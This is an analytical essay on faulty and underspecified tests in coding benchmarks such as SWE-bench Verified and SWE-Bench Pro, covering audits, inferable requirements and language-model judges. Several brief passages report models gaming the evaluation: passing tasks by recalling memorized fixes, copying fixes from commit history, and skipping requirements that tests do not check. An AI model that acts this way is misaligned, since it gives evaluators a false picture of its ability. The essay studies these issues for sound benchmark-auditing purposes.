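Verified has 38.8% of its tasks in this group. If the resolve rate within the group stayed the same, GPT-4o would score

0.388 × 65% ≈ 25%

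on Verified. The actual score was eight points higher than this, and the assumption is far more generous to the alternative explanation than is plausible.

OpenAI compared the benchmarks more directly by calculating the resolve rate at each difficulty level, averaged over all the scaffolds. If Verified only had a larger share of easy tasks, the rate within each level should be the same in both benchmarks. OpenAI found that rates within levels were higher on Verified, most clearly in the two levels under an hour, which contain most of the tasks. It concluded that the screening had removed impossible tasks from every level rather than removing difficult ones.

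The comparison works only because the annotators estimated difficulty as if any vague issue had already been clarified. A five-minute change that nobody could guess from the issue therefore belongs in the easiest group, and including it lowers that group's resolve rate. If annotators had rated such tasks as written, many would have been in the hardest group, and removing them would have looked like removing hard tasks.

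But this assumption also weakens the conclusion. An agent can solve some vague issues by working out what the user probably wanted, and the difficulty estimate may not include that work. Removing such a task raises the resolve rate at its difficulty level even though the task was possible. The comparison shows that agents found the removed tasks harder than the estimates imply, but not whether those tasks were impossible or merely confusing.

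A rough calculation suggests that the removed tasks were a mixture. The 31.7% of tasks that passed the screening and the 68.3% that failed it together have to produce the original score of 16%. If x is GPT-4o's resolve rate on the tasks that failed, then

0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x = 16%,

which gives x ≈ 8%. This is only a quarter of the resolve rate on Verified, so the removed tasks were much worse for GPT-4o. But if they had all been impossible, x would be close to zero (some of the 8% could be wrong patches that weak tests accepted). OpenAI itself thought that the filter was probably "overzealous".

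The 8% is approximate, because the two scores may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, using default settings where it didn't know the original ones. It had also just helped build more reliable grading software, which could account for a little of the rise.

Another possible objection is that the screening may have kept the easier tasks within each difficulty level. The levels are broad enough to group a 20-minute task with a 55-minute one, and tasks with rejected tests tend to have much longer fixes. SWE-bench Lite provides a partial check because, according to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), it leaves out tasks with fixes that touched several files or were too complex. If smaller fixes raised the resolve rate within a level, the rates should be higher in Lite than in the original benchmark, but OpenAI reports that they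 were about the same within each level.

This makes the objection less convincing, but it also raises a small problem for OpenAI. Lite also left out poorly described issues and tests that focus on error messages, which should have raised the rates within each level if such tasks were a large part of the problem. Lite's filter may have been too crude to catch many of them, and OpenAI notes that it wouldn't have caught all the faults the annotators were looking for.

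The time estimates are approximate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which compares models with paid human programmers, reports that annotators underestimated how long the easiest Verified tasks would take, more so than for other tasks. This matters less for OpenAI's comparison than it would for a claim about actual working hours, as long as the annotators made the same mistake for kept and removed tasks.

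Running current models on the removed tasks would be a sharper test. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, lists results for Verified by difficulty, and the leading models now resolve 90 to 100% of the tasks at every level. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, resolves 97% of the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes and 98% of those estimated to take one to four hours. If such a model often failed the removed tasks at the same levels, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the failures. Its successes would be harder to interpret, because it might have passed an impossible task by reproducing a memorized answer, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

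## What did later audits find in benchmarks that had been screened?

OpenAI audited two benchmarks whose tasks people had already screened, and found many faulty tasks in both. It returned to SWE-bench Verified because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It published that audit in February 2026, and in July it published a similar one of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement.

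### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI ran o3, one of its reasoning models, on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI gives no cutoff for "consistently". At least six experienced software engineers then independently reviewed each task, compared with three annotators per task in 2024. If any of the engineers flagged a problem, another team checked it.

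The reviewers found serious problems in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests (35.5%), 26 had wide tests (18.8%) and 7 had other problems (5.1%). OpenAI says in its summary that all 82 have tests that reject correct code, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the 75 with narrow or wide tests, since it doesn't describe the problems in the other seven.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks reviewed, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Those tasks make up 27.6% of Verified, and the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of all 500. If the reviewers judged the 82 correctly, the true share of faulty tasks is at least 16.4%, because they didn't look at the other 362. o3 solved those reliably, but a test can require something unstated that models happen to get right. Aggarwal and Hu found likely examples among tasks that nearly all the top agents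 pass, including a test that requires a de-duplicated list to be in one fixed order.

At least one press report, The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, applies the 59.4% to "the benchmark's tasks" rather than only to those OpenAI audited. That would be 297 tasks, more than twice as many as OpenAI audited, and at least 159 of them would be tasks that o3 solved consistently.

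Faulty tasks are likely to make up a large share of a model's failures even when most of a benchmark is sound. Suppose Verified has exactly 82 faulty tasks and 418 sound ones. A model that failed all the faulty tasks and 56 of the sound ones would have 138 failures, 59.4% of them on faulty tasks. A better model that failed all the faulty tasks but only 20 of the sound ones would have 102 failures, 80% of them on faulty tasks. OpenAI's percentage therefore depends on its choice of o3, and would probably have been higher with a stronger model.

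Models can still pass some of the faulty tasks. The leading models now resolve at least 90% of Verified's 500 tasks, so each fails at most 50. Each must therefore pass at least 32 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI describes as "extremely difficult or impossible", whether by luck, good guesses or memory of the original fix.

### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were invalid. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand for unclear issues and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of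 the submissions had solved, the total would be 10%.

To get 10% of 500 tasks from a rate of 35%, Brand and Denain must have applied that rate to about 143 tasks, which is close to the size of OpenAI's pool. The two estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers judged 59% of their tasks faulty, while Brand and Denain judged only 35% of their sample invalid. Chance doesn't easily explain this gap. Even if Brand and Denain chose their 40 tasks at random, the 95% confidence interval for their rate runs from about 22% to 50%, which is below OpenAI's 59%.

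Leniency doesn't explain it either, since Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict to estimate an upper bound. For example, they counted a task as invalid because the issue reports a failure with negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes, though many developers would have fixed both at once. The number of reviewers may matter more. OpenAI had at least six people look at each task, and a single objection triggered a second check, so a subtle fault was less likely to be missed.

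The 10% is also not a firm upper bound, because it assumes that every task solved by at least three of the five submissions is valid. Brand and Denain were confident in the benchmark partly because the maintainers had merged every fix, but that is little evidence that the tests would accept a different fix.

### How SWE-Bench Pro tried to prevent the fault

OpenAI's screeners had discarded underspecified tasks, but Scale AI, the data company that built SWE-Bench Pro, had people add the missing information. It also collected much longer tasks, which involve more decisions that the tests can depend on. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's average reference fix changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. Brand and Denain report averages of 5, 14 and 50 lines for the three difficulty levels that contain nearly all of Verified's tasks.

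To find tasks, Deng and colleagues compared consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project's code. They kept pairs in which the later commit fixed a bug or added a feature and came with evaluation tests. The public set contains 731 tasks from 11 repositories. Another 1,134 tasks are private. For each task, people wrote a specification with up to three parts:

- The problem statement describes the problem in the style of a GitHub issue. Its writers drew on the original issue, pull request and commits, and added missing information where necessary.
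- The requirements describe how the finished code should behave. The writers based them on the reference fix and the hidden tests. For a web service, for example, they might list the addresses it should respond to.
- The interface gives the names of classes and functions that the tests expect. Only some tasks have one. Deng and colleagues added it because models often failed by choosing a different name.

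An interface note could have included `get_annotation`, and a requirement could have specified the return value `"0-0-0"`. Annotators also removed evaluation tests that were too broad or had little to do with the description. To catch unreliable tests, the builders ran each set three times and dropped any test that didn't pass every time.

The approach had two weaknesses. The requirements were supposed to describe the expected behavior without prescribing an implementation, which can't work when a test checks how the developers happened to write the reference fix. The writers also worked from the fix and the tests, and it is hard to notice that a text omits a detail you already know. The surest way to find such omissions is to have someone else try the task. But Scale Labs' own description of the process, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists only three human checkpoints: building the environment, writing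 the specification and verifying the tests. None of them requires a developer to solve the task from the text alone.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro on the evidence that it seemed less contaminated than Verified. It reported no audit of the tests until July. In that audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two separate ways.

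In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspected each task's repository, ran tests and studied the failed attempts. With the repository, they could check whether a seemingly missing requirement followed from nearby code or the project's conventions. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set.

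In the other review, five trained engineers looked at each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference fix before seeing the automated analysis, which made them less likely to just agree with it. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

Besides the 74% overlap in categories, OpenAI reported that "not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task. That is hard to reconcile with the 37 of 286 tasks that the engineers seem to have cleared. "Flagged" may refer only to the 200 tasks from the agents' review, in which case the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49 more.

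Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these percentages are also lower bounds. They should be closer to the true rate than the 16.4% for Verified is, because the filter was applied to every task, not only those that one model had failed.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. It named no replacement and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June for a different reason. Some models had copied the fix from a project's commit history, The Decoder reports.

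Other people had raised doubts about Pro on an online forum. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a reviewer who had checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help urged readers not to switch to it. The most common problem in that sample was lenient tests, which often barely checked the requested feature. Another person audited the whole set and concluded that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

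### Scale AI's answer

Scale AI gave its most substantial answer in October, when Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI, another AI company, published SWE-Bench Pro V2. They cited OpenAI's estimate without disputing it and reported that they had repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. One of the paper's two lead authors had also co-led the original benchmark, so the team had some reason to play down the faults, but it reported more of them than OpenAI had.

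Dan and colleagues argue that some faults become visible only once agents are good enough to reach them. This is plausible, since the best model resolved 23.3% of the tasks when the benchmark came out, and a test requiring an exact error message matters little if the patch doesn't work. Their last round of audits gives the argument some support. In one audit, they compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. In another, they studied failed attempts by strong agents and flagged 54 tasks, of which 39 were new.

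But the same numbers limit the argument. Four-fifths of the 200 tasks flagged in that round were flagged by comparing documents that Scale AI already had when it built the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers checked these flags and rejected them on 45 tasks. More than half of the rejected flags claimed that the instructions gave away the solution, which is a separate problem from missing requirements.

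Claude Opus 5 resolves all but four of the 642 tasks that remain in V2 (99.4%), which suggests that a large part of the earlier failures came from the tasks and the grading. The comparison with the 80.3% that models had reached on the original is imperfect, because 89 tasks were discarded and the models may remember some of the fixes from training. Dan and colleagues conclude that the repaired benchmark is still useful for comparing systems below the frontier, whereas OpenAI would rather start again with tasks written for the purpose.

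### Why 30% and 66% are compatible

Most of the 480 tasks in Scale AI's count had problems other than missing information. In 247, the main defect was in the grading software or the environment. Another 22 gave away part of the solution, and 21 were classed as "miscellaneous", mostly rewordings that fixed no defect. OpenAI's count includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Excluding these tasks from both counts leaves roughly the number in which a correct patch can fail because the specification is incomplete or wrong.

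| | OpenAI's agents and researcher | OpenAI's engineers | Scale AI's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged broken, repaired or removed | 200 | 249 | 480 |
| Grading, leaked solutions and miscellaneous | no separate count | no separate count | 290 |
| Tests that check too little | about 30 | about 69 | 34 |
| Remaining tasks | about 170 (23%) | about 180 (25%) | 156 (21%) |

The three results nearly agree once low-coverage tests are excluded. Those tests account for most of the gap between OpenAI's two reviews, and the engineers reported them more than twice as often as the agents did. The forum estimate of 15 to 24% fits as well, since it also leaves out tests that are merely too lenient. Subtracting the low-coverage tasks gives only an approximate figure, because OpenAI's engineers could give a task several labels, and some tasks in the third row may also have strict tests.

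Audits that start from known complaints produce lower figures. The makers of SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another repaired edition, started from 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty. Aggarwal and Hu recount that the makers revised 75 of them because their tests were too narrow. Those 75 tasks are 10% of the public set, but this figure counts only faults that people had reported.

One widely reported figure is the share of correct patches that a benchmark's tests reject. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, drew 30 random tasks each from Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations on them, with three attempts each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, Pro's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct, compared with 1.1% for DeepSWE.

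This rate is a share of patches, not of tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks are faulty. A rate of about 25% could mean that a quarter of the tasks rejected every correct patch, or that half of the tasks each rejected half of their correct patches. Repeated attempts at the same 30 tasks also tell us little about the other 701, and a few bad tasks in the sample could have changed the result a lot. Datacurve also had an interest in the comparison.

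### Is Pro worse than Verified?

The human audits of Verified and Pro can't be compared directly, because OpenAI reviewed only the tasks o3 had trouble with in Verified but screened the whole public set of Pro. Aggarwal and Hu used the same automated method on both benchmarks and flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. If their method is equally accurate on both, Pro's added requirements did not make up for its longer fixes.

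Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, compared several other benchmarks and found that the share of tasks with missing details seems to depend on where the specifications come from. It was a third or more when the specifications were release notes or summaries by language models, but almost zero when people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. These results look more favorable to screening than OpenAI's, but Ding checked only for names, file paths and literal values that the tests depend on. That method can miss tests of unrequested behavior, such as the Django test that adds two lazy integers.

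The audits also may not have found the same tasks, even though their totals are similar. OpenAI's 170 or so and Scale AI's 156 could overlap almost completely, or much less. A task-by-task comparison would show how much, but OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He argues that every leaderboard score should come with the audit results behind it, including the hidden requirements that the tests assume.

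## Which unstated requirements should a competent developer infer?

Every count of faulty tasks depends on a judgment about what developers should work out for themselves. An auditor who expects more of developers will count fewer tasks as underspecified, and might have kept the task about negative hours and minutes that Brand and Denain rejected.

People answer this question differently because they disagree about what benchmarks should measure. Some think a test is fair only if the specification supports what the test checks, because otherwise an agent can do everything the task asks and still fail. Others think that filling gaps is part of an engineer's skill, and that a task with every detail spelled out only measures how well an agent follows instructions.

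### Gabor's git clone

Jonathan Gabor, who audits coding benchmarks, asked GPT-5 mini to write a small clone of git, the program developers use to record versions of their code. The clone passed some simple tests, but Gabor looked more closely and found four problems. Two broke explicit instructions, so he could catch them by adding tests. The third was a defensible design choice. The fourth let users commit and modify files outside the repository, which is dangerous, but the instructions didn't rule it out.

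Gabor wrote that, as an auditor, he would call a test for escape from the repository overly strict, since it would penalize the agent for something the instructions didn't mention. Task authors could add a sentence forbidding it, but if they did the same for every constraint and edge case, the agent would have nothing left to think of. Gabor argues that agents can't replace developers unless they work out such details themselves. He ran the task a few more times with GPT-5.2-codex, a stronger model, with updated tests and the safety requirement still unstated. It did better overall, but in 75% of the runs its program still allowed escape. That figure is rough because there were so few runs.

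A developer could have inferred this requirement because without it the program might damage unrelated files, which no user would want. Git's own refusal to add files from outside the repository is a weaker reason, since a minimal clone leaves out most of what git does.

Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified's selection of clearly written issues with unambiguous solutions is necessary for grading but leaves a biased sample of real programming work. Software engineers also seem to want agents that can fill gaps. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) analyzed the rules engineers had written for their coding agents. The expectations it identified include using context to fill in missing information and learning the right patterns from existing code. However, the engineers had also written down many project-specific conventions, so they evidently didn't trust agents to infer everything.

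*SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) tests noticing gaps as a separate skill. An agent receives an early proposal for a change to a project such as Rust or Kubernetes, along with the code and past design discussions, and must identify what the proposal leaves out or gets wrong. Its score depends on how many of the maintainers' original objections it finds. The best agent scored 44.4%, although agents get no credit for valid objections that the maintainers missed. Even experts differ on which gaps matter; Hamblin and colleagues note that one reviewer may focus on performance and another on backward compatibility.

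Noticing a gap is different from filling it the way the developers did, though. In SpecBench, it is enough to point out that a proposal doesn't cover some case, but an agent graded by hidden tests has to choose the behavior the tests expect. For example, noticing that Slak's ticket doesn't specify the return value doesn't lead a developer to `"0-0-0"`. Gabor's argument therefore justifies testing for unstated requirements only when the developer has something to infer them from. The stricter side already concedes some of this, since issues with blanks to fill in were acceptable under OpenAI's 2024 rubric if there was a sensible interpretation.

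### What could settle a requirement

The conventions of the language or its standard library sometimes determine an unstated requirement. For example, the test for the Django task expects "invalid int value", which is `argparse`'s standard error wording.

Nearby code can settle others. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe a task on Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens for language models. Its encoder, written in Rust, rejects text containing surrogates, which are code values that normally represent a character only in pairs. The existing Python function catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks that called the encoder without this recovery. The patch passed all 18 functional checks, but a developer who had read the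 existing function should have known that the new code needed the same protection. (The task did ask for the recovery to stay in place when chunking was off, which a reader might take to mean that it was optional otherwise.)

A developer who looks at only a few examples can easily infer a convention that the rest of the code doesn't follow. In Jinja, a library that fills in text templates, the filters `first` and `random` return a special undefined value when the input is empty, but not every filter that reduces a list to one value does this. For an empty list, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. He et al. use such counterexamples to narrow the rule to filters that select an item: `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`. They don't count `min` and `max` as independent evidence, because the two share a helper function.

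Some requirements come from a project's conventions. Jinja's contribution guide requires a changelog entry with every code change. When Qwen 3.5 Flash extended one of the filters, it wrote tests, updated the documentation in the code and passed 171 functional checks, but it left out the changelog entry. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of such rules, includes a rule only if the contribution documents state it as mandatory and a checker can inspect the result. Limiting the benchmark to written rules is sensible because unwritten conventions are weaker evidence. Django's convention of starting parameter names with `can_` would have misled a developer trying to guess the name `edit_only`.

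A developer can infer some requirements from common sense about safety even when no file in the project mentions them, as in Gabor's case. For other requirements, the only evidence is the reference fix, as with the name `get_annotation` and the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning. A test that requires either of these is unfair.

An auditor who sees only the issue and the tests can't tell these groups apart, because the deciding evidence is often elsewhere, so OpenAI gave its investigator agents the repository when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. The repository can also contain evidence against a test. For example, Django's handling of other invalid dates is evidence against the test for `"0-0-0"`.

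Agents often fail to use the available evidence. He and colleagues tested three inexpensive models on 121 tasks, pairing each task with the project norms that applied to it, for 1,024 pairs in total. In 670 of these pairs, the task description left out the norm. On average, the models met only 43 to 52% of the omitted norms in each task. They did much better on norms about how the code behaves (88 to 96%, including those the task stated) than on norms about accompanying work such as tests, documentation and changelogs (25 to 34%). Even when given a guide to each project's norms, they met only 50 to 61% of the omitted ones. An agent's failure to meet a requirement is therefore poor evidence that the agent couldn't have inferred it.

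### Two invented cases

Suppose an issue describes a new Jinja filter called `longest`, which returns the longest item in a list, and a hidden test checks that the filter returns the undefined value for an empty list. The issue doesn't mention empty lists, but the test is fair because all five existing filters that select an item return the undefined value in this case.

Suppose the issue asks for `median` instead. The median of an odd number of items is one of the items, like `max`, but the median of an even number is calculated, like `sum`, by averaging the middle two. The same nearby code that settled the first case therefore doesn't settle how `median` should handle an empty list. Python's own `statistics.median` raises an error. Returning the undefined value is probably still the best guess, but a competent developer could defend raising an error, and a test that rejects this is hard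 to justify.

In the second case, which concerns safety, an issue asks for a page where a shop's customers can download invoices by file name. A hidden test requests `../../passwords.txt` and checks that the page doesn't return the file. This is fair because no competent developer would defend a page that exposes the shop's passwords. But if the test also requires the response code 404 ("not found"), it rejects a page that returns 403 ("forbidden"), even though that page also protects the file.

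A developer can infer that the page must refuse the request, but not which status code it should send. Auditors therefore need to judge each assertion separately, because one test can check some requirements that a developer could infer and others that they couldn't. Gabor's test of his git clone would be fair if it checked whether a file outside the repository had changed and accepted any error message.

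### Benchmarks that leave requirements out on purpose

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) applies a similar standard. Its 100 tasks come from recent pull requests, but the instructions read like messages from a colleague. One bug report describes a database whose replication lag keeps growing although everything else seems to work, and the agent has to find out why. Snorkel AI reports that the median instruction is 31% as long as SWE-Bench Pro's.

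Snorkel AI considers three kinds of test fair:

- tests of behavior that the instruction requests
- tests of consistent practices in the codebase that affect how it works, such as using the existing authentication framework for a new endpoint
- tests of general good practice with no defensible alternative, such as limiting or paginating a response that could contain 20 million items

The agent should be free to make most other choices itself. In one task, it adds support for multi-step tasks to Harbor, a tool for running evaluations. The original developer put the steps in a directory called `steps`, but an agent that calls it `stages` should pass too. Tests written in advance can't easily allow for such differences, so for new features a second agent reads the submitted patch and writes tests to fit it, following an expert's instructions on what to check.

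*Zero2Repo* has to specify much more, because its agents start with an empty workspace and have no existing code to learn from. Its specifications set the package names, argument conventions, return types and error types that the hidden tests use, but leave the architecture and algorithms to the agents.

The Harbor task also shows that experts can miss an inferable requirement. Harbor already ran a health check after setting up an ordinary task, so a developer could infer that each step of a multi-step task needed one. But the developer who wrote the feature hadn't thought of it. Harbor's maintainer caught the omission in review, which an agent in a benchmark doesn't get. The health check wouldn't count as an inferable requirement if every competent developer had to meet such requirements on the first attempt.

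On Snorkel AI's October 2026 leaderboard, four models share the top score of 34.7% for solutions that are both correct and of acceptable code quality. Claude Opus 5 leads on correctness alone, with 62.1%. To check that the tasks were possible, Snorkel AI wrote a guided version of each with extra hints, and agents solved all but about five of these. This shows that agents can pass the tests when given enough information, but not that they could have inferred what the hints supplied. For example, a guided version of django-14725 that mentioned `edit_only` would also be solvable.

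Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, use a different check for everyday requests to a phone assistant. A user who asks it to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. Two experts had to confirm that each requirement was more than its author's preference and that the agent could discover it without tricks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model met every requirement and at least one other failed. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Because this selection excluded scenarios that every model passed, the score doesn't measure how often agents miss such requirements in ordinary use.

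### TestJack's account of what a reader can infer

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to define inferable requirements formally. Their system, TestJack, audits patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests by writing new tests for requirements that the official ones don't check. When a patch fails a new test, TestJack has to decide whether the fault lies with the patch or with the prompt. To do this, Yao and colleagues divide the unchecked behavior of the reference fix into three parts:

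- stated behavior, which the prompt explicitly requires
- implied behavior, which follows from the prompt together with the documented behavior of the repository
- incidental behavior, which the reference fix happens to have but the prompt doesn't require

A patch must have the stated behavior and needn't have the incidental behavior. The implied part is harder, because it depends on what the reader knows. Let A be the implied behavior that the task's author intends and R the part of it that a reader can infer. The gap is then

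Δ = A \ R,

the behavior that the author takes for granted but the reader can't work out. To the reader, anything in Δ looks incidental. A hidden test is unfair if it checks behavior that is incidental or in Δ.

Yao and colleagues don't look for such tests, however. They assume that the official tests check only what the prompt requires, and use Δ to decide whether their own new tests are fair. They found gaps of this kind in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, but no agent failed because of them, since the official tests don't check the behavior involved. These tasks would become underspecified only if someone added tests for that behavior.

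Yao and colleagues acknowledge that what a reader can infer is "not directly observable", so they use the evaluated models as readers. A model counts as skipping a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip an unstated requirement, TestJack attributes the failures to the prompt. Otherwise, it treats the requirement as inferable and rejects the patches that fail the new test.

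The majority rule measures what models do, which may differ from what they could infer. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may recognize a requirement and still skip it, because training on tests doesn't reward untested behavior and many agents are told to keep their changes small. Jinja's changelog requirement is written in its repository, but if most models left out the entry, under the majority rule the omission would count as a fault in the prompt.

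The rule is also circular for Gabor's purposes, because a benchmark that applied it could never show that most models lack a skill developers expect of them. GPT-5.2-codex allowed escape from the repository in most of its runs. If most other models did the same, TestJack's rule would classify the requirement as one a reader couldn't have inferred.

### When nearly every agent makes the same choice

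A choice can also be arbitrary even though nearly every agent makes it. Suppose an issue asks for a way to limit how many times a program retries a failed download, and the hidden test uses the name `max_retries` for the new parameter. The names `retries` and `retry_limit` would be just as good, and nothing in the project favors any of the three. Even if nine out of ten agents choose `max_retries`, their agreement doesn't make the name inferable. Aggarwal and Hu's test for the order of a de-duplicated list may be a real example.

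Agreement alone doesn't show that the agents inferred the answer. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked three models to solve the same short programming problems repeatedly and compared what the resulting programs did. One problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer. The models settled on a single wrong answer for 23 to 55% of the deliberately vague or contradictory versions of problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises.

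"Wrong" here means only that the answer failed the benchmark's tests. For the mixed list, the largest number is arguably the more natural answer, so an auditor might blame the task rather than the model. Ten matching answers are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. If a model gives a different answer with probability ε, the chance that none of ten attempts gives it is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is above 5% for any ε below about 26%. Richter and Papadakis would have needed about 300 attempts per problem to rule out alternatives that appear more than 1% of the time.

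Different models can also agree on a behavior that differs from the reference fix. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task on Textual, a library for text-based interfaces, that adds a flag called `is_following_end` to a scrolling log. The prompt doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference fix makes it false in that case, presumably because a log that doesn't scroll isn't following anything. All 30 audited patches made it true whenever the view was at the end. Both readings are coherent, but every patch would have failed a test of this case.

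Models may agree because the task and repository point to one answer, or because they learned similar habits from similar training data. They may also remember the original fix, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Changing the task or repository would help separate the first two explanations. For example, if the project's other parameters ended in `_limit`, agents that follow the project's naming would switch to `retry_limit`, while agents that rely on habit would keep `max_retries`. Giving the task to human developers who haven't seen the fix would be another check.

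An arbitrary test does less harm in practice when agents share the same habit. If every agent picks the name `max_retries`, none will fail a test that requires it, though the test would still be unfair to a developer who picked another name. But on long tasks, even near-agreement can make many correct patches fail. If a test suite depends on five independent choices and agents match each one 90% of the time, only about 59% (0.9⁵) of otherwise correct patches will pass.

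## Can underspecified tasks be detected from the specification and the tests alone?

Reviewing hidden tests by hand is slow, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts the price of human annotation at about $100 per task. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models rate all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 112 others for $94 in total, or about seven cents per task.

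The models had only the specification and the tests, so they could miss evidence in the repository. But comparing the two texts is enough to reveal many of the faults, such as a test for an exact error message that isn't in the issue.

### How the STCG judge works

Aggarwal and Hu call their measure the Spec-Test Coverage Gap (STCG). Each judge is a language model that receives the specification, the names of the evaluation tests and the test patch, then decides whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass the tests.

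The answer depends on which fixes count, because one can contrive a fix that fails almost any test. Aggarwal and Hu therefore count only fixes that a competent developer could plausibly write from the specification. They also exclude patches that handle the reported input but fail on closely related ones.

The judge gives the task a score from 1 to 4. The examples below come from the judge's prompt.

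| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behavior that the specification describes, almost word for word | The issue says `q.clear()` leaves items in the queue, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also things that a careful reader would infer | The issue says `round_half(2.5)` returns 2.0 instead of 3.0, and the test also expects −3.0 for −2.5 |
| 3 | Visible behavior, but only one of several valid choices passes | The issue asks for a clear error when the export format is unknown, and the test requires one exact message |
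| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a user with an emoji in their name crashes, and the test calls a private helper and expects a question mark in place of the emoji |

A score of 3 or 4 means that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. The example for a 2 arguably should be a 3, because the issue fits two common rounding rules. Rounding halves up turns −2.5 into −2.0, while rounding them away from zero gives −3.0, and the test accepts only −3.0.

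Before scoring, the judge works through the requirements one by one:

1. It notes what the specification says is wrong or missing, and whether it names a function or only describes a symptom.
2. It lists everything the evaluation tests require of a fix, including the names they call, the values and messages they check, and the inputs they use.
3. It marks each requirement as settled by the specification (quoting the text), settled by convention or existing code, or open.
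4. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would violate it, or explains why there is none.
5. It scores the task by its most overspecified assertion.

In the Django task about joining lazy strings, the ticket specifies the behavior checked by the two template filter tests, but not the behavior checked by the third test, which adds two lazy integers. A fix inside the filter would fail that third test. The test also exercises a different part of the code from the one in the ticket, so under these rules the task should get a 4, however fair its other tests are.

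The fourth step requires the judge to produce a counterexample instead of relying on an impression that the tests look strict. The counterexample counts even if the judge expects most developers to make the same choice as the tests. The judge would therefore flag a task whose tests require an arbitrary parameter name like `max_retries`, even if nine in ten agents picked that name, whereas the name would count as inferable under the majority rule of Yao and colleagues.

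Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each score every task, and the lower score is final. A task is flagged only if both models give it at least a 3, a rule Aggarwal and Hu chose to avoid false alarms. In OpenAI's 2024 screening, by contrast, a single objection was enough to remove a task.

### How accurate the judges are

To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks already known to be faulty or sound. They took the faulty tasks from earlier human audits: 112 that OpenAI had left out of Verified after all three annotators objected to the tests but not to the issue, and 75 from Pro that SWE-Bench Pro Verified had repaired because their tests were too narrow. For sound tasks, they chose 157 from Verified that all three annotators had accepted and that at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved with substantially different patches.

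They developed the prompt on 40% of these tasks, froze it and scored the remaining 206 once. They had decided beforehand that the judges should catch at least 70% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flag at most 15% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty tasks caught, from OpenAI's screening (67) | Faulty tasks caught, from Pro (45) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 65 (97%) | 35 (78%) | 4 (4%) |
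| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 65 (97%) | 35 (78%) | 4 (4%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 65 (97%) | 40 (89%) | 17 (18%) |

Together, the judges caught 100 of the 112 faulty tasks, or 89%. They did worse on Pro, which Aggarwal and Hu attribute to its longer specifications. Pro's requirements and interface notes state many names, signatures and messages, so more of what the tests check counts as specified.

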